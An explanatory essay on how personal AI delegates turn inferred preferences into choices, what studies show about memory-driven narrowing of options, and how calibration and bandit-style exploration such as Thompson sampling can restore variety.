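# Deliberate friction, exploration and re-confirmation in personal AI delegates

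## What personal delegates do and how their guesses become choices

A personal delegate is an AI system that chooses and acts for one person, based on a model of that person's preferences. A chatbot answers questions, and a recommender system, such as the one that fills a streaming service's home page, ranks options, but both leave the final action to the person. A delegate completes the purchase or booking itself, so someone whose delegate buys their coffee may not learn which one it picked until the bag arrives.

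Many people are glad to hand over decisions of that size. But the delegate works partly from guesses, and a guess can settle what someone eats or where she sits without her deciding it. Designers can return some decisions to the person by having the delegate offer an unfamiliar option now and then, letting old guesses expire, repeating a question, or barring the delegate from making certain decisions alone. These steps take up some of the time and attention that the delegate was supposed to save, and much of the difficulty is knowing when they are worth it.

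### What current delegates can do

Meta and OpenAI launched delegates in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse runs on its own virtual computer in the cloud and can book travel, fill in forms, send email and negotiate on a person's behalf. Much of what Meta advertises is domestic. Muse can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggest a dinner party menu and recall the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. Meta also promotes Muse's ability to make suggestions unprompted and act on details the person mentioned only once.

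OpenAI's delegates are called dots. Fried explained in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (2026) that the user gives a dot a goal and sets boundaries for what it may do alone, and the dot then works in the background and contacts the user when it needs something. Dots went first to business customers and Pro subscribers, and on December 2 OpenAI opened them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, also from OpenAI, lists everyday jobs such as catching a rise in an internet bill, requesting a refund when a recently bought television drops in price, and watching for apartments that fit the user's budget and preferences.

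According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a new dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, the facts about a user that the chatbot carries from one conversation to the next. It keeps learning the user's preferences and way of thinking as the two work together, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement.

Muse checks with the person before it buys something or sends an email, and US subscribers can approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, as Keverenge reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026). These checks are approval prompts, which are requests to allow or refuse one action that the delegate has already chosen. They protect the person's money but do much less to correct a delegate that is wrong about what the person wants.

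### How a guess becomes a choice

A stated preference is one the person has expressed explicitly, such as "I'm vegetarian". An inferred preference is one the delegate has guessed from behaviour or conversation. The inferred profile is the whole set of preferences that the delegate attributes to the person. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 account of how ChatGPT's memory works, makes a similar distinction. It lists "implicit preferences" alongside instructions and preferences like vegetarianism. Its example is the very safe inference that a user who lives near San Francisco should get local suggestions.

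In a less safe case, a delegate plans dinners, orders groceries and books travel for a woman named Hanna, who likes window seats but has never told it so. Last spring a colleague booked two work trips for her and chose aisle seats, as the colleague always does. The delegate finds the two confirmations in Hanna's email, infers that she prefers the aisle, and stores "prefers aisle seats" in her profile without noting who made the bookings. When Hanna asks for a flight to Lisbon, the delegate follows this entry and reserves aisle seat 14C. Hanna notices at the gate but doesn't think it worth a message. The delegate treats the lack of a complaint as a success and counts the Lisbon flight as further evidence that she prefers the aisle.

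The mistake starts with the inference, but the last step makes it persist. People say nothing about a seat because they like it, didn't notice it, or find changing it more trouble than sitting in it.

An invented example illustrates how far this can go. Suppose the delegate starts at 50% confidence in the aisle and updates by Laplace's rule of succession, which divides the number of aisle bookings that went well plus one by the total number of bookings plus two. The colleague's two bookings raise its confidence to 3/4, or 75%. If the delegate then books the aisle itself on ten more flights, all without complaint, its confidence rises to 13/14, or about 93%.

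Suppose a traveller who prefers the aisle accepts an aisle seat in silence 99 times in 100, and one who prefers the window does so 95 times in 100. The colleague's bookings carry no information about Hanna, so the right starting point for the ten flights is still 50%. Each flight she accepts in silence multiplies the odds that she prefers the aisle by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Ten of them multiply the odds by about 1.5, which gives a probability of 60%. The delegate reached 93% because it counted a colleague's habit, and then its own bookings, as Hanna's choices.

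Even the 60% depends on Hanna being a little more likely to complain when she dislikes a seat. If she never complains about seats, the delegate learns nothing from her silence, however often she flies. It might learn something from booking a window seat, but a delegate that always picks the seat it believes she prefers will never book one. The same problem applies to less similar options, such as a night train instead of the flight. Hanna cannot accept or refuse a train she is never offered, so the delegate has no record of her response to trains and no reason to suggest one.

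An approval prompt doesn't close this gap. If the delegate asks whether to book seat 14C on a Friday morning flight to Lisbon and Hanna says yes, she approves the day, price, airline and seat together, and the delegate learns only that the package is acceptable. Muse keeps an audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do, but a list of actions doesn't show the options that never became actions.

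*Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a real case of the same blindness. Illingworth had told an AI tool that collects research to bring back only peer-reviewed work. Then much of the useful material in the field, AI in education, began to appear as preprints and as white papers from AI companies, and for months the tool left it out. It never reported an error, because "the only symptom of a rule like that is an absence". Colleagues kept emailing papers that the tool should have found, and eventually Illingworth thought to read its memory file. Illingworth had stated this preference outright, yet the rule still hid useful material. An inferred preference should be harder to catch, since the person has no rule to remember. Most travellers also lack colleagues who would tell them about the seats they weren't offered.

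*Dreaming*, OpenAI's showcase for memory, contains a milder instance. It shows two ChatGPT answers to the same request for help with a trip to Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests dinner on the first night at a hawker centre, a large hall of cheap food stalls, and names several others for the following days. With memory, it favours restaurants that take reservations over hawker centres on the first night, because the user dislikes cramped solo seating, and ranks hawker centres last among five things to do. OpenAI presents the second answer as better, and it may well be. The answer also includes the reason for the preference, so the user can object. If a delegate simply booked the tables, the user would get a pleasant series of restaurants without seeing a reason they could object to.

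### What ChatGPT has stored about its users

Two studies have examined how entries get into ChatGPT's memory, which is relevant to delegates because a dot starts from that memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 entries from 80 users, who had obtained copies of their data under European data protection law and donated them. The researchers searched the user's message immediately before each entry for wording such as "remember", "note that", "save" or "forget", and found it in 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without a detected request. Only 25 of the 80 users had ever asked for a memory update.

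A keyword search misses requests that use other words ("from now on, call me Jo"). The trigger terms that Dash and colleagues list are also English, while 60% of their participants came from Germany, Italy, France or Spain. Zaman and Hoque (2026) partly address these problems in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*. They searched the chat histories of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for request phrases in several languages, including Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. They also accepted near matches to catch typos and mixed spelling, with a tolerance set after reading 200 messages by hand. Over 95% of the entries still had no detected request. The true share of entries made without a request is probably somewhat lower in both studies, since neither method catches every phrasing, but only a great many missed requests would change the overall finding.

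Both studies counted entries from ChatGPT's older system of saved memories. OpenAI writes that this system relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something, but the two studies suggest that instructions were a small minority of the cues. The newer system, which OpenAI calls dreaming, is designed to draw on many conversations in the background without depending on requests.

The 96% includes preferences that people stated but never asked ChatGPT to keep, so it is not the share of entries that were guesses. For example, ChatGPT might save the fact that someone is vegetarian after they mention it while asking for a recipe. Dash and colleagues found that 84% of entries were directly grounded in what users had said. About one in six were not, and I would not take the 84% as a measure of how well the memory fits the person.

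An entry can match a conversation accurately and still be wrong about how long the preference lasts or why the person had it. Zaman and Hoque found this with health, where the memory condensed passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. The equivalent in Hanna's kitchen would be that she asks for mild soups during a week with a sore throat, and the delegate turns this into a permanent profile entry, "prefers mild food".

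People can inspect and correct some of this. Muse users can tell it to forget specific things, and ChatGPT users can read and edit a summary of their memories. But Caswell reported in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (2026) that the summary covers the highlights and users cannot see the whole profile. Global Memory Workshop's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) likewise criticises personalisation systems in general for giving people little view of how they are represented and limited means of correcting it. Even full access would be of limited help, because Hanna would have to open her profile and notice the line about aisle seats, and an uneventful flight to Lisbon gives her no reason to look.

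### Friction and where it enters the cycle

If Hanna has no reason to look for the question, the delegate has to bring it to her, which adds a step. Friction is a step a designer adds on purpose that requires time or thought from the person before something happens.

Interface designers more often use "friction" for obstacles they want to remove, and their usual model of success is the one-click purchase. A smaller group of researchers argues for putting some obstacles back. In *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions*, Anna Cox and colleagues (2016) proposed "microboundaries", small hurdles before an interaction that interrupt automatic behaviour and give the person a moment to reflect. Zeya Chen and Ruth Schmidt (2024) applied the idea to AI products in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* and counted unexpected discoveries among the benefits.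 Both papers mainly argue for a way of designing. Their argument seems stronger for delegates than for ordinary apps, because an app user still has to click, even if unthinkingly, while Hanna does nothing when the delegate settles on her seat. But a delegate that stops at every step saves nobody any work, and people stop reading prompts they see too often.

The four techniques enter the cycle at different points. Exploration changes the action. The delegate offers or tries an option that the profile does not rank first, so Hanna sometimes gets a window seat and the delegate gets some evidence about whether she likes it. Expiry works on the stored entry, so "prefers aisle seats" lapses because of its age, even if no evidence contradicts it. In re-confirmation, the delegate asks Hanna directly about a preference it treats as settled, instead of continuing to count her silence as agreement.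 Active choice comes just before the action, and the delegate books only after Hanna has picked among several options, none of them preselected.

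## How picking the likeliest option narrows a person's choices

Hanna's delegate was wrong about her seat, but a delegate can narrow what she gets even when everything in its profile is right. The profile records how often she wants different things, yet the delegate can order only one dinner tonight.

### The best guess is the same every night

Suppose that when Hanna picks her own dinners, 50% are Italian, 30% Thai and 20% Ethiopian, in no predictable order, and that the delegate knows these proportions exactly. A natural way to score the delegate is by how often its pick matches the one she would have made that evening. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) scores personal agents this way when they choose among apps that do the same job, such as six services for ordering a cappuccino. An agent gets one point for using the service the user wanted and nothing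 otherwise. Its expected score is the probability that it picks an option times the probability that the person wants that option, added up over all the options.

A delegate that always picks the likeliest cuisine orders Italian every night and matches Hanna 50% of the time. One that samples in proportion to her tastes matches her 38% of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04). No strategy beats 50%, because switching an evening from Italian to Thai lowers the chance of a match from 50% to 30%. So even with perfect knowledge of Hanna's tastes, a designer who tunes the delegate for matches gets one that never orders Thai or Ethiopian food.

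Entropy measures how varied the dinners are, which the match rate doesn't capture. It is the sum of each option's share times the base-2 logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed. The unit is the bit, which is roughly one well-chosen yes-or-no question. Someone guessing Hanna's dinner would first ask whether it's Italian, which settles it half the time, and otherwise ask whether it's Thai, which settles the rest. That takes 1.5 questions on average, slightly more than the entropy of her mix, which is about 1.49 bits. The delegate that samples in proportion has the same entropy as her mix, while the one that always serves Italian has an entropy of 0 because no questions are needed.

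Over 30 evenings, Hanna would have eaten about 15 Italian dinners, nine Thai and six Ethiopian. The likeliest-option delegate orders 30 Italian dinners and is right on 15 evenings. The sampling delegate is right on only 11 or so, but its mix of cuisines over the month is close to hers. Which one is better depends on whether she minds a wrong dinner more than a month without her usual mix. If she badly wants Thai tonight, getting Ethiopian for the sake of variety doesn't help. For dinners the mix probably matters more, but for airline seats she may not care about variety at all, and then always booking the likelier seat is fine.

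The narrowing also depends on the delegate being unable to predict when Hanna will want each cuisine. If she ate Thai every Friday and the delegate knew it, it would pick Thai on Fridays and her mix would stay the same. Current models can't predict individuals nearly that well. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites 19 studies in which researchers built "digital twins" of people from detailed personal data. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's answers was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less.

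### Letting GPT-4o choose for Facebook users

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested whether language models narrow people's choices. Their Study 1 used data from myPersonality, a Facebook app active from 2007 to 2012 whose users shared their profiles for research. The researchers took 1,000 American users and 110 pages that each of them followed, for a total of 110,000 real choices. They used ten of each user's pages to describe that user and randomly sorted the other 100 into 50 pairs. GPT-4o then chose one page from each pair.

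A generic agent was given no information about the user, while a personalised agent was given the user's age and gender, the ten pages, and a 20-line profile that GPT-4o had written from the user's status updates. For comparison, the researchers also picked one page from each pair at random.

They scored each set of choices on three measures. Distinctiveness is high when the chosen pages have few followers. Topical diversity is the entropy of the pages' categories, such as music or sports, rescaled from 0 to 1. Psychological diversity measures how much the typical follower's personality differs from page to page.

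The generic agent lowered distinctiveness and topical diversity by 0.21 standard deviations each (Cohen's d), but raised psychological diversity by 0.12. The personalised agent lowered distinctiveness by only 0.08, topical diversity by 0.31 and psychological diversity by 0.09. Personalisation therefore preserved more of the user's unusual tastes, but concentrated the choices on fewer topics.

These effects are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.31 means that a set picked by the personalised agent would be less varied than a random user's baseline set about 59% of the time. A difference of 0.08 lowers that to 52%, and no difference would give 50%. The researchers dropped about 8,000 of the 50,000 pairs because an agent had failed to name one page clearly, and most of those failures came from the generic agent.

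The baseline is a bigger problem, because it doesn't show how people choose. It draws at random from pages the user already follows, as the sampling delegate in the dinner example does, so it preserves the user's mix by design. Nobody knows which page of each pair the user would have picked. In this dataset, Eminem had 12,353 followers and Édith Piaf had 69. Someone who follows both might also pick Eminem more often when forced to choose, in which case part of the measured loss would be ordinary human behaviour.

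But the pairs also limit how far an agent can narrow a person's choices. Suppose Hanna's delegate had to choose between two dinners drawn at random from her usual mix, and always took the cuisine she eats more often. She would still get Thai 21% of the time and Ethiopian 4% of the time, because some pairs contain no Italian dinner. The entropy would be 0.97 bits, instead of 0 if the delegate could always order Italian. A delegate free to order anything could therefore narrow her choices more than the effects in Study 1 suggest.

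### Comparing agents with people's own choices

Study 2 has a better baseline. Its 348 participants picked 10 to 15 titles from each of three catalogues, which listed 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts, for a total of 12,097 choices. They had uploaded their ChatGPT histories, and GPT-5.2 wrote a 20-line summary of each person. GPT-5-mini then picked the same number of titles from the same catalogues, with or without the summary.

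Some participants saw the titles in random order, some in an order meant for a general audience and some in an order that ChatGPT had personalised. When people did the choosing themselves, the order made almost no difference to how varied or unusual their choices were.

The generic agent's picks were far less distinctive than the participants' own (d = 2.20), but had more topical and psychological diversity (d = 0.29 each). "Psychological diversity" here means how far apart the titles' descriptions are in meaning. The personalised agent's picks were more distinctive than the participants' (d = 0.74). Their topical diversity was no different, and their psychological diversity was slightly lower (d = 0.18).

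This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Matz and colleagues write that Study 2 replicates the patterns of Study 1, but for personalised agents the loss of distinctiveness reversed, the loss of topical diversity disappeared, and only one small drop remained.

Variety dropped much more when the agent picked titles one at a time instead of all at once. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, from the participants' own choices. A minus sign means the agent's picks were less varied, and differences of 0.04 or less are not statistically significant.

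| What the agent knew | Topical, all at once | Topical, one at a time | Psychological, all at once | Psychological, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | +0.29 | −0.80 | +0.29 | −0.15 |
| Summary of ChatGPT history | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Titles the person had picked | −0.04 | −1.58 | −0.29 | −1.04 |
| Summary and titles | −0.02 | −0.83 | +0.03 | −0.65 |

The prompts may explain this difference. An agent that picks 12 films together can notice that nine of them are thrillers. When agents picked one film at a time, those without the person's titles got a shorter catalogue each time but no record of their earlier picks, so they couldn't balance them. The agents with the titles did see their earlier picks, but the prompt listed each one among the films that the person "has previously chosen". Hanna's delegate had the same problem with the aisle seat,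 when it took its own choice as evidence of her taste.

One complication is that agents that knew a person's titles had to pick new ones, so the person's favourites were already gone from the catalogue. But this was equally true when the agents picked all at once, and then they lost little or nothing. A delegate picks one at a time if it orders each dinner on the day, and all at once if it plans the week's dinners on Sunday. Planning ahead looks like an easy way to protect against the loss, and it doesn't require asking the person any questions.

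The personalised agents also generally picked no more varied a selection for participants who chose widely than for other participants. The exception was the agent that had participants' titles, especially when it picked everything together.

### What newer models do

GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini are well behind current models, and Matz and colleagues tested only OpenAI's agents. Newer work still finds this narrowing. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6-Sol, with five kinds of memory system. They extracted 1,000 preferences from real chatbot conversations and paired each with an open question on the same kind of subject but in a different situation, so that the preference could influence the answer without being the obvious basis for it. They then sampled ten answers to each question, grouped the answers that would be equally useful to the person, and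 computed the entropy of the groups.

With memory, the entropy of the answers fell by 34.1% on average. GPT-6-Sol had the largest average drop. Its answers had an entropy of 1.46 bits without memory, about as varied as Hanna's dinners. With memory, the figure was between 0.67 and 1.02 bits, depending on the memory system. All ten answers were equivalent for about 6% of questions without memory and about 34% with it. Simple measures users could take did not bring variety back to its level without memory.

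When the models received the whole conversation history instead of a memory system's selection from it, the entropy of their answers stayed about the same as without memory. Tan and colleagues infer that processing memories plays an important part in the loss of entropy. Alternatively, the models may have overlooked a preference buried among dozens of unrelated conversations, whereas a memory system presented it directly. Under either explanation, a short profile narrows answers more than the full history does, and a delegate like Hanna's works from a profile. However, the experiment measures how much answers vary when the same question is repeated, and most people ask once. It therefore applies better to a dinner order that recurs every evening than to a single request for advice.

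Recommendations can also be varied for each person but similar across people. *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026) compares profiles written by a language model with a simpler method that aggregates each user's history. The written profiles produced lists that were about 4% more diverse internally, but the recommendations across all users covered about 80% less of the catalogue. Hanna could get a varied list without knowing that her neighbours got much the same one. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points to early evidence that shopping agents concentrate demand on a few products, and that a model update can substantially change which products those are. If the same holds for dinners, a model update could change what Hanna eats.

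### Preferences applied where they don't belong

A delegate can also narrow Hanna's choices by applying a correct preference on the wrong occasion. She eats Italian food half the time at home, but if she asks where to take three colleagues in Lisbon, that habit is a poor guide.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called RPEval. Each item pairs a request with a stored preference, and the model has to decide whether the preference should dominate the answer, support it or play no part. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to fall asleep to. The researchers generated 8,255 items with the help of GPT-4.1 and used a manually verified test set of 953.

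When a stored preference should have been ignored, people made the right decision 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small model Qwen2.5-7B 6%, even though the prompt told all of them to judge whether the memory applied. With several stored preferences at once, people judged all of them correctly in 73% of cases and the models in 2% to 6%. One of the most common faults in the models' written answers was what Feng and colleagues call a filter bubble, in which the assistant offers only things that fit the preference even though general suggestions would also have suited the request.

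Feng and colleagues also report that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. This holds for DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but the smallest model did worst of all. With only four models and one exception, the evidence for a trend is weak. Their remedy has the assistant consider how the person would have phrased the request if they had wanted the preference applied. For example, someone who wanted music with driving rhythms at bedtime would probably have mentioned it. In written answers involving several preferences, 24% handled every preference correctly with this method, compared with about 7% for the best of the simpler prompts in that comparison.

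Models newer than GPT-5 have the same problem. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair had the same request and preference, but the preference should have guided the answer in only one. The models applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs, and got both answers right in only 3.6% to 18.3%. When they could pick from four ready-made replies, they got 24% to 66% of pairs right, so they often recognise a suitable answer that they would not have written.

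In one test case, a user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and has just enough credit on their wristband for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 recommended skipping the urn and going to another shop later. Lu and colleagues count this as a failure, although someone that particular about coffee might well agree with the advice. The situations are synthetic and another model graded the answers, so I would treat the exact percentages with some caution, but the gap is too wide for a few debatable cases to explain. More elaborate memory may not help either. In *OP-Bench* (2026), which tests for irrelevant, repetitive and flattering uses of memory, adding a memory system lowered models' scores by 26% to 61%, and the more sophisticated systems tended to do worse.

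### Calibration

Calibration lets a delegate keep Hanna's mix without asking her anything. It means offering options in proportion to a person's interests. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) introduced the idea with the example of a viewer who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. That viewer's recommendations should be about 70% romance and 30% action. A recommender that optimises only for accuracy can fill the whole list with romance.

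The usual method starts from a ranked list of candidates, often the top 100, and builds a shorter list one item at a time. At each step it adds the item that most improves (1 − λ) × relevance − λ × mismatch, where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the mix counts. Mismatch is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which multiplies the person's share for each category by the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the list's share, then adds up the results. Ten dinners split five Italian, three Thai and two Ethiopian match Hanna's own shares, so the mismatch is zero. For a split of seven, two and one it is 0.13 bits, and it grows without limit as the list's share of any of her cuisines approaches zero.

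Calibration is more reliable than sampling. A delegate that draws each dinner at random from Hanna's mix would leave Ethiopian food out of about 21% of weeks (0.8 to the seventh power). A calibrated plan for ten dinners always includes two Ethiopian ones, with the specific dishes still chosen by relevance.

*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) shows why a shortlist can be calibrated without any such correction. In its example, the person will consume only one item from the list, and the values of items in the genre they want follow an exponential distribution. A second Italian dish then adds half as much expected value as the first, a third dish adds one-third as much, and so on. With Hanna's proportions, the best ten-dish shortlist has five Italian dishes, three Thai and two Ethiopian, but the best shortlist of one is Italian. A delegate that orders without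 showing options therefore loses a reason for variety that an ordinary recommender has.

There is little evidence from real users. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in a survey also called *Calibrated Recommendations*, reviewed 53 papers and found that 88% relied on offline tests with existing data. Only one reported a field test, in which balancing popular and less popular items promoted the less popular ones without reducing clicks. In the study closest to Hanna's kitchen, 32 people rated recipes that an app suggested based on their shopping. They rated calibrated suggestions significantly higher than ones chosen purely for similarity, and slightly higher than ones from a general diversity method.

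Spotify has since tested a refinement on its home page. In *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025) argued that calibrating to past averages treats tastes as fixed, although the balance people want between music and podcasts changes with the hour, the day and the device. Their system learns a target mix for each situation. Compared with calibrating to the last 90 days of listening, it raised the play rate for the podcasts people were shown by 36.6% and the overall play rate by 3.9%. Spotify has used it since March 2025. The comparison group also had calibrated pages, so the test doesn't show how much calibration itself adds, but it does suggest that a person's historical average can be the wrong target. Hanna's delegate might do better with one mix for weeknights and another for weekends.

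Calibration doesn't account for whether a preference suits the occasion. Making half of Hanna's restaurant bookings in Lisbon Italian would match her history but not the purpose of the trip. Calibration also ignores variety within a category, so 15 identical margherita pizzas fill a 50% Italian share as well as 15 different Italian dishes do. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach point out that calibration can even reduce variety for someone whose history has only one theme.

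Above all, calibration reproduces the mix already in the delegate's records. If Hanna has never eaten Georgian food, its share in her profile is zero, so a calibrated plan never includes it, however much she might like it. The problem is worse for her flights. The delegate's records contain only aisle bookings, so the calibrated choice is an aisle seat on every flight.

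## Offering options from outside the inferred profile

Hanna's delegate can't find out whether she likes Georgian food until she has a chance to eat some. Exploration gives her that chance. Researchers have worked for decades on how often to explore, recently with ads and videos, where a bad trial does very little harm. A delegate can use their algorithms, but it spends Hanna's money, so it has to run trials more carefully.

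### How an algorithm decides when to explore

The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and wants to win as often as possible over many plays. Trying an unfamiliar machine gives the gambler information but may mean missing a win on a familiar one. For the delegate, each cuisine is a machine and a dinner Hanna likes is a win.

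An algorithm that always picks the option with the best record can get stuck. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The algorithm estimates a 50% success rate for any option it hasn't tried. If it starts with the worst option and succeeds twice, it keeps choosing that option, because even a 70% record is better than the 50% it estimates for the others.

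The simplest remedy is for the delegate to pick at random on a fixed share of decisions, perhaps one in ten. Over 30 evenings, Hanna would get about three random dinners. Random picking wastes trials on options the delegate already has strong evidence against. In another of Russo and colleagues' examples, one option has succeeded 600 times in 1,000, a second 400 times in 1,000, and a new third option twice in five. Random picks test the second and third equally often, although the second is almost certainly worse than the first and the third might be better.

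Upper confidence bound algorithms avoid this waste. They score each option by an optimistic estimate of its value, given the evidence so far, and pick the one with the highest score. An option that has rarely been tried could still be very good, so it scores high until a few trials narrow the range of its plausible values.

Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, uses chance instead of optimism. It draws one plausible success rate at random for each option, then picks the option with the highest draw. In the example with the newcomer, it picks the leader about 82% of the time, the newcomer about 18% and the other option almost never. Those percentages are also the probabilities that each option is the best.

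Suppose Hanna has liked nine of ten Italian dinners and has never tried Georgian food. The delegate can represent its beliefs about how often she would like each cuisine with a Beta distribution, a probability curve over rates from 0 to 1. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) sets the curve's two parameters to the number of likes plus one and the number of dislikes plus one. Italian food gets Beta(10,2), which has an average of 10/12, or 83%. Georgian food gets Beta(1,1), which makes every rate equally likely.

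If the Italian draw is x, the Georgian draw exceeds it with probability 1 − x. Averaged over all Italian draws, that is 1 − 10/12, or about 17%, so the delegate orders Georgian food one evening in six. If Hanna dislikes her first Georgian dinner, the Georgian distribution becomes Beta(1,2). The chance of exceeding x falls to (1 − x)², which averages 1/26, or about 4%. If she likes the dinner, the average chance rises to 29%.

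Upper confidence bounds can use the same curves. One version scores each cuisine by a high quantile of its curve, a value that the true success rate probably doesn't exceed. At the 95% quantile, Italian food scores 0.97 and Georgian food 0.95, so the delegate orders Italian. At the 99% quantile, Georgian food scores 0.990 and Italian food 0.986, so the delegate orders Georgian, and one dislike then lowers the Georgian score to 0.90. The delegate makes the same choice every evening until the evidence changes, whereas its choices vary under Thompson sampling.

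Thompson sampling also has a mathematical guarantee on regret, the total success an algorithm gives up compared with always picking the best option. With K options and T decisions, its expected regret grows no faster than √(KT ln T), up to a constant, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. But Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* that such advantages may not carry over to real recommenders, where feedback is noisy and late.

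The guarantee is also little help in predicting Hanna's first few months. With ten untried cuisines instead of one, at least one of them beats Italian on 74% of evenings, so on most evenings she wouldn't get her usual dinner. The figure is this high because the delegate starts with a flat curve for each new cuisine, which amounts to assuming she would like it half the time. If the delegate instead starts by treating each one as though she had already disliked it once, the figure falls to 27%. A designer therefore controls the amount of exploration through these starting assumptions, even though the algorithm has no explicit setting for it.

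### What exploration cost on video platforms

The clearest measurement of the trade-off comes from Facebook Watch, Meta's video service. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-week experiment there with a system that used links between users and the creators they watched to find creators a user had never interacted with but might like. The system chose among these creators using Thompson sampling. For users who received exploratory videos, these made up about 6% of what they saw.

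The researchers also trained two versions of the recommendation model, one with data from exploratory videos and one without. They removed some ordinary data from the first so that both training sets were the same size. Combining the two conditions gave four groups of users, and the table compares three of them with the group that had no exploration of either kind.

| Saw exploratory videos | Model learned from them | Engagement | Strong connections to creators |
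|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| No | Yes | +0.28% | No significant change |
| Yes | Yes | No significant change | +3.50% |

A "strong connection" means that a user engaged with the same creator at least a certain number of times within a certain number of days. Meta kept both numbers confidential. Without feedback into the model, exploration reduced engagement somewhat and produced few new connections. With feedback, the increase in connections was more than six times as large and consumption didn't change significantly. A delegate that orders Hanna a Georgian dinner and never learns how it went is exploring without feedback. She risks a dinner she may not like, and her later dinners don't improve.

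Strong connections are Meta's own metric, and they show that people came back to a creator, which isn't quite the same as being glad to have found one. But the design measures the downside of exploratory content separately from the value of the data, which an ordinary comparison of two groups can't do.

Su and colleagues measured a different benefit on a Google short-video platform with billions of users. They distinguish user exploration, which introduces people to new interests, from item exploration, which gives new or little-watched videos an audience, and they mainly study the second. An ordinary experiment would miss the effect of item exploration, because a video that became popular in one group would also appear in the other. The researchers therefore split the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users explored their own 5% of the catalogue.

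In the group with slots reserved for new and little-watched videos, 58.5% more videos earned over 1,000 positive interactions within a week of leaving the exploration programme. Over three months, the number that passed much higher thresholds rose by about 50%. In a separate four-week test, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users, and the number of satisfied daily users fell. They infer that exploration improves people's long-term experience by enlarging the catalogue. This is plausible but indirect, since the test made the catalogue smaller and, as they note, the benefit of enlarging it may level off.

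In Hanna's case, a larger catalogue would help new restaurants and hotels find customers. She might benefit eventually, but the restaurant benefits first, and she pays for the meal. Another result from the same study is closer to a benefit for her. When the researchers ranked videos with a form of Thompson sampling for six weeks, the number of topics on which people responded positively rose by 1.25%.

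### Teaching the delegate and widening the person's experience

Exploration can teach a system about a person, and it can widen what the person encounters. The Facebook Watch experiment shows that either effect can occur without the other. Users who saw no exploratory videos still got slightly better recommendations, because the model had learned from users who did see them. In the opposite case, people saw new creators but the model learned nothing from their reactions.

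Booking Hanna a window seat mostly helps the delegate learn that she likes windows, which she already knows. Once it has recorded that preference, it has no reason to keep experimenting with her seats. A Georgian dinner, however, gives Hanna something new whether or not it changes her profile. She might enjoy an unfamiliar dinner every month for years without acquiring a new favourite.

A bandit algorithm suits the first purpose much better, because it explores to find the best option and then explores less and less. If Hanna liked 95% of her Italian dinners and 80% of her other dinners, Thompson sampling would end up ordering Italian almost every night. Always picking the most likely option narrows her choices in the same way, but with less exploration at the start.

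A delegate that is supposed to widen Hanna's experience therefore needs a separate allowance for unfamiliar options, one that doesn't run out as the delegate becomes more confident. One dinner in ten could come from a cuisine she hasn't eaten in the past year, for as long as she wants that. The designer should judge this allowance by what Hanna thinks of the dinners rather than by how much the delegate has learned, which is the right measure for the window seat.

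### Choosing the alternatives

A random alternative doesn't depend on the profile being right, but it tends to be a bad suggestion. In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested random picks in the video feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app. They inserted videos from categories that a user hadn't seen recently, and the number of newly encountered categories rose by only 0.12%, which isn't statistically significant.

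Each time someone opens the feed, Taobao's ranking model scores hundreds of videos and shows only a few. Fan and colleagues' better method collected high-scoring videos that hadn't been shown over the previous 30 days, kept those from categories the user hadn't seen lately, and made them candidates for the feed again. Users encountered 3.47% more new categories and watched 2.62% more videos to the end, while total views didn't change significantly. Most of the gain disappeared when the method used unshown videos from only one day.

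They attribute the failure of random picks to overconfidence. In their data, the model predicted about 15% more clicks than it got on videos from unfamiliar categories, compared with 4% on the rest. When they boosted unfamiliar videos indiscriminately, the excess rose to 24%. A delegate that starts with generous assumptions about ten untried cuisines makes a similar mistake.

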